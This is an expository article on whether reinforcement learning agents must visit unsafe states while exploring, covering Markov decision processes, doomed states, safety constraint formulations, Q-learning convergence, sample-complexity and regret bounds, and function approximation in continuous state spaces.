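# Exploration risk in online reinforcement learning: must an agent visit unsafe states in order to learn?

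## What is online reinforcement learning, and what makes a state unsafe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns how to act from the results of its actions. A designer assigns a numerical reward to what happens, and the agent changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns while acting in the environment that matters, such as a real road or hospital ward. It usually starts without knowing what many of its actions do, so it explores by taking actions to learn their effects rather than because they look best now. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a poorly chosen action may destroy the agent or leave it in states it cannot get out of. Whether an agent could learn without ever running that risk depends partly on how learning works and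 partly on what one means by "unsafe", "optimal" and "never".

### The decision process

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list of six items:

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, T, d_0, r, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. The transition probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

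A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy collects a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and its return is their sum, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it two roles. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum of discounted rewards stays finite even when the task never ends. Discounting also favours earlier rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at the next step. Then, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of a tenth of a second, the task lasts about two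 seconds on average, which is short for controlling a vehicle.

The value function is the return that an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,]$$

The action-value function $Q$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,]$$

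For the best possible policy, $Q$ satisfies an equation that many learning algorithms try to solve:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by choosing the highest-valued action in each state. If there are only a few states, it can store these values in a table. If states vary continuously, it needs a function approximator. This is a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, that estimates action values in states the agent has never visited.

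Learning has a price even when nothing breaks, and the usual measure of it is regret, the total reward lost while learning. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines it as the expected loss from following the learner's policies instead of the optimal one. Over $K$ episodes (separate runs of the task, each starting in state $s_1$), with policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, it is

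$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big)$$

If the best policy earns 100 per episode and the learner's first three policies earn 60, 80 and 95 on average, the regret is 40 + 20 + 5 = 65. A crash adds to regret only by reducing reward, so low regret does not guarantee safety. Regret also depends on which policy the learner is compared with. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) use the best policy that never reaches an unsafe state. This seems fairer, because the learner is not penalized for missing rewards that only an unsafe policy could collect.

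### Three places to get experience

Reinforcement learning carries exploration risk only when the agent learns online. The agent can instead practise in a simulator, where a collision does no physical damage. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in simulation and then ran them, without further training, on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. The agent can also learn offline, from a fixed dataset collected earlier by another policy. Levine and colleagues stress that in offline learning the policy does not act in the environment until training is over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the policy's safety then depends on how well the dataset covers the situations it will meet.

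Both routes need something that may not exist. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) observe in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that perfect simulators are rare in robotics and driving, because the physics is complicated and data for a particular task are scarce. They add that an agent that trains in a simulator and then keeps learning on the real machine still faces uncertainty once it leaves the region it knows to be safe. A simulator can greatly reduce the problem, but any learning after deployment is still online learning.

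### The car and the wall

An unsafe state is one that breaks a stated safety limit. Xiong and colleagues give each state $s$ a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1 and call the state unsafe if $c(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. People set this limit, and they can usually do so without knowing how the system moves, for example by counting any collision as unsafe.

For example, the state of a car driving straight towards a wall has two parts, its distance from the wall and its speed. The unsafe states are those in which the car reaches the wall while still moving. Its brakes slow it by at most 5 m/s², so from speed $v$ it needs $v^2/(2 \times 5) = v^2/10$ metres to stop, which is 2.5 m at 5 m/s, 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s.

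When the car is 8 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it has hit nothing and broken no limit. But even if it brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s. This is a doomed state, meaning one that breaks no limit yet but from which no choice of actions is certain to avoid an unsafe state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives a similar example with a car and a pedestrian, and uses the term "irrecoverable", while Xiong and colleagues use "potentially unsafe".

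Doomed states are the reason why a list of forbidden states is not enough. The designer can write down "do not touch the wall", but the line between 8 m and 12 m at 10 m/s depends on the brakes, and the agent may not know the brakes. If it did, it could find every doomed state by working backwards. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, $H$ the last step of the episode, and $\Delta_h(s,a)$ the set of states that have some chance of coming next after action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Xiong and colleagues start from $U_H = U$ and repeat

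$$U_h = U_{h+1} \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a,\ \Delta_h(s,a) \cap U_{h+1} \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

The recursion adds a state to the set when every action from that state has some chance of leading to a state already in the set. The doomed states are those in the final set that are not themselves unsafe.

In the car example, each step lasts one second. The first pass adds states such as 0.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s, because the car travels another 2.5 m in the next second even under full braking. The second pass adds the state 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s. Full braking moves the car 7.5 m and slows it to 5 m/s, which is the state added in the first pass, and gentler braking leaves it closer and faster or already in the wall. The state 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s never joins the set, because full braking brings the car to 4.5 m and 5 m/s, and then to a standstill 2 m from the wall.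 Some policy avoids unsafe states altogether exactly when the starting state never joins the set.

The words "some chance" make this a strict test. Suppose that in each second of braking there is one chance in a thousand that the tyres slip and the brakes give only 2.5 m/s². In the worst case the car now needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the recursion adds the car at 12 m as well, although a driver who brakes at once will hit the wall only about once in a thousand tries. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each action has exactly one outcome, so a doomed car is certain to crash. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) uses a graded measure from earlier research, in which the risk of a state under a policy is the probability that the run ends in an "error state", one that brings damage or injury. This is closer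 to how engineers talk about brakes, but a promise of no accidents at all requires the strict test.

Why not just attach a large negative reward to the crash and let the agent work out the rest? Thomas and colleagues calculated how large the penalty must be. They assume that a doomed car crashes within $H^*$ steps, and they treat the crash as permanent, with a reward of $-C$ at every step thereafter. Any safe action then has a higher $Q^*$ than any unsafe or doomed one as long as

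$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H^* = 10$, any $C$ above about 0.11 will do. The size of the penalty is therefore not the obstacle. The agent has to know the values in the penalised task before it drives at the wall, and to compute them it needs to know how the car moves.

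A trap is a set of states that the agent cannot leave once it has entered. It need not be unsafe. A delivery robot that rolls down a ramp too steep to climb has broken no limit and may keep running at the bottom for years. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of an agent that drops a glass and has only glue to mend it with, and points out that an irreversible move does no harm if the states after it are as rewarding as those before it. If they are less rewarding, regret against the best policy grows in proportion to time, however well the agent acts afterwards. A robot that earns 0.6 less reward per step at the bottom of the ramp has lost 6,000 after 10,000 steps and 60,000 after 100,000. Many learning algorithms rule out traps by assuming that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint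 Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remark that this assumption fails in many practical applications, since an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action.

### How safe is safe?

"The agent must be safe" can mean at least three different things, and two of them allow accidents.

The weakest is a limit on expected cost per episode. Wachi and colleagues list it among the most popular formulations, partly because it has the same mathematical shape as the value function:

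$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma_c^{\,h}\, c(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le \xi$$

Here $\xi$ is the allowance and $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs. This requirement permits occasional unsafe visits. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and $\xi$ is 0.01. Ignoring discounting, a policy that crashes once in a hundred episodes meets the requirement, so 10,000 episodes of training may contain a hundred crashes. Xiong and colleagues object that low-cost steps can also offset a high-cost one. Suppose an episode has ten steps and an allowance of 5, meant as 0.5 per step. Nine steps at 0.4 and one at the maximum of 1.0 add up to 4.6, which is within the limit.

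A stricter requirement is that the limit hold at every step with high probability. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write this as $\Pr(c_k \le 0) \ge p$ for each step $k$, where $c_k$ is positive if the system breaks the limit. It matters whether $p$ applies to each step separately or to the whole episode. If each of 100 steps is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, the chance of an episode with no violations is only about 37%. One way to address this is to divide a total allowed probability of violation among the steps, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does. A total of 0.01 divided evenly over 100 steps allows 0.0001 for each. Mestres and colleagues instead require the agent to stay within the safe set for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$.

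Limiting the probability that an episode includes any unsafe step is not equivalent to limiting expected cost, measured here as the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. Suppose one policy spends 50 steps in unsafe states in one episode out of every hundred, and another spends a single step there in every second episode. Both average half an unsafe step per episode, but 99% of the first policy's episodes have no unsafe steps, compared with 50% of the second's. A small enough limit on the expected number does also limit the probability, because the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of them. Both kinds of limit make unsafe visits rarer but still allow them.

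The strictest requirement is that the limit is never broken: $c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi$ at every step, with probability 1. This alone rules out occasional unsafe visits, and for the car it also rules out doomed states. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) argues that many real limits are of this kind, and gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. A limit on the average cost would still allow the robot to drop the glass occasionally.

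Even a limit that forbids unsafe states entirely must specify when it applies. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods whose final policy is safe from methods that keep every policy safe during training. A method of the first kind can end with a policy that meets the strictest limit, yet crash many cars during training. The second kind is the relevant one for exploration risk. Yang and colleagues use "safe exploration" in this sense, requiring every intermediate policy to respect the limit too.

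### The argument that the risk is unavoidable

A common argument says that no online learner can meet that standard. It has three steps:

1. An optimal policy takes unlimited experience, so the agent can never stop trying things.
2. Continuous state spaces force the agent to rely on function approximators, and their estimates can be wrong.
3. Exploration therefore enters unsafe states.

Researchers have stated shorter versions of the conclusion. García and Fernández write that under random exploration, an agent must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. Xiong and colleagues call zero violation impossible for an agent that initially knows nothing about its environment, and Yang and colleagues say that trial and error will inevitably break the limits when the model is completely unknown. All of these statements assume that the agent starts without prior knowledge,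 a condition missing from the three-step argument.

Suppose the car's designers don't know exactly how good the brakes are but can guarantee a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². From 10 m/s, the car then needs at most 12.5 m to stop. It can brake hard 13 m from an obstacle, stop after 10 m, and calculate from that distance that the true deceleration is 5 m/s². The guaranteed minimum lets it learn this without entering a state where a crash is unavoidable.

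## Why does an optimal policy take unlimited experience?

The claim that an agent can never stop trying things comes from a theorem about Q-learning. This algorithm estimates the best action values $Q^*$ from experience, without first building a model of how the environment works. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair, meaning each combination of a state and an action. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates one entry:

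$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the right-hand side of the equation for $Q^*$, estimated from a single try and the current table. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards that estimate. Suppose the entry is 40, the reward is 1, the largest entry in the next state is 60, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The term in brackets equals 60.4, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the entry rises to 42.04.

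Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to its true value $Q^*(s,a)$ with probability 1, provided that rewards are bounded and that for every pair

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i(s,a) = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i(s,a)^2 < \infty$$

where $\alpha_i(s,a)$ is the step size at the $i$-th try of action $a$ in state $s$. The proof covers finite tasks in which the agent stores its values in a table. The condition that Watkins and Dayan call the most important is only implicit in the formulas: the experience must include infinitely many tries of every action in every state. They add that, when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions. This remark goes further than the theorem, because it concerns all learning methods and not just theirs.

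### What each condition does

The first sum has to be infinite so that an entry can move far enough away from a bad starting value. Suppose the step sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to only 1. Each update keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the old entry, and the product of these fractions, 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, never falls below 0.288. If the entry starts at 100 and every try returns 0, the entry stays above 28 however often the agent tries the action.

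A constant step size of 0.1 avoids that problem but breaks the second condition. Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal chance, so its value is 50. Each try moves the entry a tenth of the way towards 0 or 100, so it keeps fluctuating around 50 with a standard deviation of about 11, no matter how long the agent continues. A step size of $1/(i+1)$ at the $i$-th try meets both conditions. In this example, it makes the entry the average of the starting value and all rewards so far, which settles at 50.

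*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the first sum already requires infinitely many tries, because no step size exceeds 1 and finitely many of them cannot add up to infinity. There is also a reason unrelated to step sizes. If one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, the second is better, with an average of 1.5. But with probability 1/32, its first five tries all give 0. An agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate may then never try the second action again, so its later experience will not correct the mistake. More tries make such bad luck less likely, but any fixed number leaves some chance of it.

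An agent that learns online must also be able to return to each state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) notes that an agent caught in a trap would try the state-action pairs outside it only finitely often. The convergence theorem therefore does not cover a robot that can permanently wreck itself, unless someone replaces it. Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires data about every pair, but the data can come from one unbroken run, many restarts or an accurate simulator.

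### Exploring forever while acting well

A correct table does not make the agent behave well. An agent that always picks its actions at random can try everything infinitely often, and its table then converges to $Q^*$, while its behaviour stays as poor as on the first day. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, set two conditions for an agent that should also come to act optimally, and called the combination "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration":

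1. The agent tries each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
2. In the limit, it chooses the action with the highest estimated value, with probability 1.

They proved that under these conditions both the estimates and the behaviour become optimal, assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof is for SARSA, an algorithm related to Q-learning that estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its exploration. The result also holds for Q-learning.

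A slowly falling rate of random actions satisfies both conditions. Suppose that on its $n$-th visit to a state, the agent acts at random with probability $c/n$, for some $c$ between 0 and 1, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The probability tends to zero, so the second condition holds. The sum $c(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots)$ is infinite, which Singh and colleagues show is enough for the first. With $c = 0.9$, the agent takes on average about 13 random actions in its first million visits to a state, and about 2 more in the next nine million. If the rate fell as $c/n^2$ instead, the expected total would be about 1.5 over all time, and at some point the agent would stop exploring. An agent can therefore keep exploring forever but do so very rarely, although the first condition, read literally, applies to dangerous actions too.

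### What finite experience can deliver

After any finite amount of experience, estimates are imprecise and the sample may be unrepresentative. The usual finite guarantee allows for both. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner must output a near-optimal policy, one whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible from every state. Let $S$ and $A$ now stand for the numbers of states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case the number of observed transitions that the learner needs is, leaving out constants and logarithms,

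$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) gives upper and lower bounds of this order for the closely related problem of estimating $Q^*$. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) reports gaps in the proof of the lower bound that Azar's group published in 2013. It proves a new lower bound for learners that fix the number of samples in advance, with an upper bound that matches it up to a constant factor.

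Take 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Values then run from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so $\varepsilon$ is a thousandth of the range, and the formula gives

$$\frac{400}{0.01^3 \times 0.1^2} = 4 \times 10^{10}$$

At ten steps per second, this is about 127 years of experience. If the designers accept $\varepsilon = 1$, or 1% of the range, it drops to about 15 months.

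The bound is high even for a task with only 400 pairs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a two-state task. In the first state, the agent earns 1 per step and stays with probability $p$. Otherwise it falls into the second state, where it earns nothing forever. The first state is worth $1/(1-\gamma p)$. In two versions of this task, the agent leaves the first state with probability 0.003367 and 0.003331 per step, which gives values of 75.0 and 75.2. To get within 0.1 of the correct value, a learner has to tell the versions apart, so it must detect a difference of 0.000036 in the frequency of an event that happens about once in 300 tries. Doing this with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 28 million tries.

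The cube in the formula comes from the same construction. The chance of leaving is of order $1-\gamma$, and the difference to detect is of order $(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon$. The number of tries needed is roughly the chance of leaving divided by the square of the difference, which gives $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$. In a larger task, any of the $SA$ state-action pairs could be the slightly better one, so the learner has to examine them all, which adds the factor $SA$.

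The figure of $4 \times 10^{10}$ is only a rough guide, because the formula leaves out large constants. With the constants included, the theorem of Chen and colleagues shows that about 112,000 samples of each pair, or 45 million in all, are too few. With that many samples, a learner that settles on one action per state fails on some task of this size with probability at least 1/4. The upper bound of Zurek and Chen, also with its constants included, guarantees success with 95% confidence only from about $6 \times 10^{14}$ samples. The true worst case lies somewhere between these two numbers. The formula does establish that ten times the precision takes a hundred times the experience.

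These bounds also assume that the learner can sample any state-action pair at will, as in a simulator, which is easier than learning online, where an agent has to reach a state before it can try anything there. An online agent does choose what to try based on earlier results, but Zurek and Chen cite a 2020 lower bound that covers such learners and is of the same order, apart from a smaller logarithm.

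The method that achieves the bound counts how often each transition occurs, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and computes the best policy for the resulting model. Chen and colleagues show that plain Q-learning needs more experience, because the amount it needs grows with the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of the third. In the example, this adds another factor of 100. They link the difference to the maximum in the update, which tends to select estimates that happen to be too high.

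For an agent whose mistakes count while it learns, regret is the more natural measure. Maran, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Local Linearity*, give the best regret that any algorithm can achieve across all finite tasks, over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, as of order

$$\sqrt{H^3 S A K}$$

This form allows the transition probabilities to differ from one step of the episode to the next. With $H = 20$, $S = 100$ and $A = 4$, and constants again left out, the regret after 3.2 million episodes is about 3.2 million, an average loss of 1 per episode out of a possible 20. After 320 million episodes, the average is down to 0.1, but the total has risen to 32 million. In the worst case, the total loss never stops growing, even though the loss per episode tends to zero. The loss per episode is highest at the start. For roughly the first $SAH = 8{,}000$ episodes, the lower bound of Chen and colleagues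 is proportional to $HK$, the most that an agent could lose.

### Events that the agent may not see at all

Rare events add a difficulty of their own. In the earlier braking example, the tyres slip in one second out of a thousand. The chance of $n$ seconds of braking without a slip is $0.999^n$, so to see at least one slip with 95% confidence the agent needs

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

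or about 3,000 tries. After 1,000 tries there is still a 37% chance that the agent has never seen one.

One slip gives only a rough estimate of how often slips occur. To estimate the probability with a standard error of 10% of its value, the agent needs about 100 slips, and therefore about 100,000 tries. If each of 400 pairs has one such rare event, the agent needs about 9,000 tries of every pair, or 3.6 million in total, to have a 95% chance of seeing them all. The number of tries needed per pair grows logarithmically with the number of pairs, and the logarithms in the bounds above arise in much the same way.

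Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns 1 more per trip than its usual route but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that loses 5,000. On average, the shortcut is worse by 4 per trip. But after 1,000 trips on the shortcut, there is a 37% chance that the robot has had no accident, and the shortcut would then look better based on its records.

If the agent makes 3,000 tries without a slip, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a slip is below about 0.001. But no number of such tries can show that the probability is zero, which the strict test for doomed states would require.

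### When finite experience is enough

Safety papers sometimes repeat the infinite-visit condition as background. For example, Ji and Filieri (2023) write in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in finite tasks as long as the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. This is correct, but it does not imply that an agent always needs unlimited experience to find an optimal policy.

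If every action in a given state has exactly one outcome and one reward, and the agent knows this, it can compute an exactly optimal policy after trying each action once in each state. With 100 states and 4 actions, this takes 400 tries, plus the steps needed to reach each untried action. If the agent can get from any state to any other, it never needs more than 99 steps to reach the next untried action, so 40,000 steps are enough. Watkins and Dayan limited their remark to random outcomes, so it does not apply to this case.

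Random outcomes are less of an obstacle if the agent knows that, in every state, the best action beats the second-best by at least some gap $\Delta$. A policy that picks a wrong action in some state loses at least $\Delta$ there. So if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\Delta$, the only near-optimal policy that picks one action per state is the optimal one, and a finite sample finds it with probability $1-\delta$. Chen and colleagues show that, in a task with a single state and rewards with a standard deviation of 1, an agent needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ tries, times a logarithm, to recognize an action as worse by $\Delta$. This is about 100 tries for a gap of 0.1 and a million for a gap of 0.001.

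An agent that does not know the gap needs unlimited experience because it cannot otherwise tell a tie from a tiny difference. But when the gap is tiny, an agent that chooses the wrong action loses little. If it stops early and settles for an action that is worse by 0.001, it loses 0.001 each time it uses that action. For most purposes, this is a good reason to stop.

Rare accidents are the exception, because they can make even a large gap hard to detect. The shortcut is worse by 4 per trip on average, but the result of a trip has a standard deviation of about 158. Leaving out the logarithm again, the robot needs on the order of $(158/4)^2$, or about 1,600, trips to detect the gap, and it can expect one or two accidents in that many trips.

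An agent that starts with no knowledge of its task therefore needs infinite experience to guarantee an exactly optimal policy, with probability 1, on every finite task with random outcomes. People who build these systems often settle for less than this guarantee. Singh and colleagues point out that agents choosing the action that looked best every time, with no deliberate exploration, produced the best backgammon program of the time and leading systems for controlling elevators, although the convergence theorem does not cover them. Prior knowledge also reduces the experience needed, since an agent has no reason to try an action that its designers already know to be worse. Without such knowledge, the worst-case counts grow with $S$, the number of states, which is infinite when states vary continuously.

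## Why do continuous state spaces need function approximation?

A table of action values improves only when the agent returns to states it has seen before, and in a continuous state space it almost never does. Suppose a car measures its distance from a wall to the nearest millimetre, up to 100 m, and its speed to the nearest millimetre per second, up to 30 m/s. It then has three billion possible states. If the car takes ten readings per second for a day and all states are equally likely, only about 120 of its 864,000 readings will repeat an earlier one. With exact measurements and some randomness in the motion, the expected number of repeats is zero. Long, Li and Wu (2026), in *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels*, give this as the reason methods that count transitions fail on continuous tasks.

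The table never learns the values of states, because each update relies on the entries for the next state, which is also new, so those entries still hold their starting values. After a million steps, the table has about a million entries that each reflect a single reward, and none for the car's current state. The agent has to estimate that state's value from its experience in other states.

### A grid is an approximator too

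The simplest remedy is to divide each variable into ten ranges and treat all states in the same cell as one state. Two variables, such as the car's distance and speed, give 100 cells. Six variables, such as the position and orientation of a drone, give a million, and 20 variables, such as the joint angles of a humanoid robot, give $10^{20}$. An agent that takes ten steps per second and never enters the same cell twice would need 10 seconds to visit every cell with two variables, 28 hours with six and about 320 billion years with 20. This exponential growth in the number of cells is known as the curse of dimensionality.

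A grid does not avoid function approximation. It is itself a function approximator, one whose estimate is constant within each cell, so the real choice is which approximator to use. Ortner and Ryabko (2013), in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a grid costs. Their agent has a finite set of actions and one state variable, which it divides into $m$ intervals, and it pools all its experience from the same interval. If rewards and transitions change gradually with the state, its regret after $N$ steps is at most, leaving out constants and logarithms,

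$$m\sqrt{N} + \frac{N}{m}$$

The first term is the loss from learning a task with $m$ states, and the second is the loss from treating different states as the same. After $10^8$ steps, a grid of 100 intervals makes each term $10^6$, so the average loss is about 0.02 per step. The total rises to about $10^7$ with 10 intervals, because the cells are too coarse, and also with 1,000 intervals, because the agent has too little experience in each cell.

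With $d$ state variables, the first term becomes $m^d\sqrt{N}$. At ten steps per second, $10^8$ steps take nearly four months. For that many steps and six variables, the best grid by this formula has fewer than four intervals per variable.

### Lipschitz continuity

The phrase "change gradually" has an exact meaning. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $L$, the Lipschitz constant, such that for all inputs $x$ and $y$

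$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

Suppose the value of braking changes by at most $L = 2$ per metre of distance from the wall. If the agent visits the state at 20 m and learns that the value there is 50, it can infer that the value is between 49 and 51 at 20.5 m, and between 40 and 60 at 25 m. If values range from 0 to 100, the visit gives no information about states more than 25 m away from that point. An agent that knows $L$ can therefore bound the error in its estimates. But to estimate values everywhere to within $\varepsilon$, it needs a visited point within about $\varepsilon/L$ of every state. The number of such points grows as $(L/\varepsilon)^d$, which is still exponential in the dimension $d$ of the state space (the curse of dimensionality).

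A Lipschitz task is one whose rewards and transitions both have this property. For transitions, Long and colleagues compare the two distributions of next states by their Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has one certain outcome, this is the distance between the two next states. Ortner and Ryabko instead compare the probabilities directly, which is a much stricter test because two certain outcomes a millimetre apart count as completely different. Even a car with perfectly predictable brakes fails it.

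A fixed penalty for a crash also breaks the assumption, because the reward jumps at the wall. Ortner and Ryabko note that a grid can cope with a few jumps if the learner knows where they are and puts cell borders there. The designer can do this at the wall, whose location is known. But the value of braking also jumps at the edge of the doomed states, and an agent that does not know how strong its brakes are cannot tell where to put that border.

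### How the cost grows with dimension

Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs*, give the best regret that any algorithm can guarantee on all Lipschitz tasks over $K$ episodes as of order

$$K^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}$$

From here on, $d$ counts the state and action variables together. The exponent comes from a search problem. Suppose the space of state-action pairs is divided into $m^d$ cells, and one cell has a slightly higher reward than the rest. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference can be only about $1/m$. To detect a difference that small in a noisy reward, the agent needs about $m^2$ tries per cell, or $m^{d+2}$ tries to test every cell. An agent with fewer episodes than this will usually miss the better cell and lose about $1/m$ per episode. The hardest case for $K$ episodes is therefore $m = K^{1/(d+2)}$, and the total loss is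 $K/m$, which is the formula above. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-Time Episodic MDPs with Poisson Decision Epochs* (2026) applies the same argument to tasks with a single continuous variable, the time of each decision, and finds that regret must grow as $K^{2/3}$.

With constants set to one, the average loss per episode is $K^{-1/(d+2)}$. To reduce it to 0.1, the agent needs $10^{d+2}$ episodes, which is $10^4$ for $d=2$ and $10^{12}$ for $d=10$. At 20 seconds per episode, this takes a little over two days for $d=2$ and about 630,000 years for $d=10$. Halving the loss takes 16 times as many episodes for $d=2$ and 4,096 times as many for $d=10$. In a finite task, it takes four times as many.

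Several algorithms achieve this exponent, and no method can improve on it for Lipschitz tasks in general. An agent can do better on a particular task if it refines its grid only where smaller cells help. In Kar and Singh (2024), *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces*, the agent splits a cell into smaller ones after enough visits. It chooses actions that might still be the best, so cells with clearly bad actions get few visits and stay large. How much this helps depends on the zooming dimension, which measures how quickly the number of near-optimal cells grows as the cells shrink. The zooming dimension can be as large as $d$, but it is at least the number of state variables because every state has at least one best action. For a task with three state variables and three action variables, it lies between 3 and 6. If each episode starts afresh and the zooming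 dimension replaces $d$ in the exponent, the agent needs between $10^5$ and $10^8$ episodes for an average loss of 0.1.

### How small differences grow over an episode

Lipschitz tasks can have a second cost, which is exponential in the number of steps $H$ per episode. Maran and colleagues proved this by hiding a bandit problem, a task with only one decision, inside a Lipschitz task. They start with a reward function $f$ that is very steep, with a Lipschitz constant of about $L_p^{H-2}$, where $L_p$ is the Lipschitz constant of the transitions. They then shrink $f$ and its noise by that same factor and build the following task:

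1. The agent's first action becomes its second state.
2. Its second action moves it to a position equal to the shrunken $f$ of the two actions, plus the shrunken noise.
3. Every later step multiplies this position by $L_p$.
4. The last step pays a reward equal to the position.

No single step is steep, but the repeated multiplication restores $f$ to about its original size. The agent can look at its position early, when it is still tiny, but this does not help because the noise is tiny in the same proportion. It must therefore solve the steep bandit problem, which has many more cells to search. The regret is at least of order

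$$L_p^{\frac{d(H-2)}{d+2}}\,K^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}$$

With $L_p = 2$, $H = 12$ and $d = 2$, the first factor is 32. The number of episodes needed for an average loss of 0.1 rises from $10^4$ to about $10^{10}$, and each further step in the horizon multiplies it by four.

This happens only if $L_p$ is greater than 1, so that the same action can drive two nearby states apart. Long and colleagues rule it out by assuming a constant below 1. If $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_p$ are the Lipschitz constants for rewards and transitions, the value function then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\lambda_r/(1-\lambda_p)$, however long the episode is. With $\lambda_r = 1$ and $\lambda_p = 0.9$, the limit is 10. Under this assumption, their regret grows with the horizon as $H^{1.2}$ for $d=3$, compared with $H^3$ for an earlier method of the same type.

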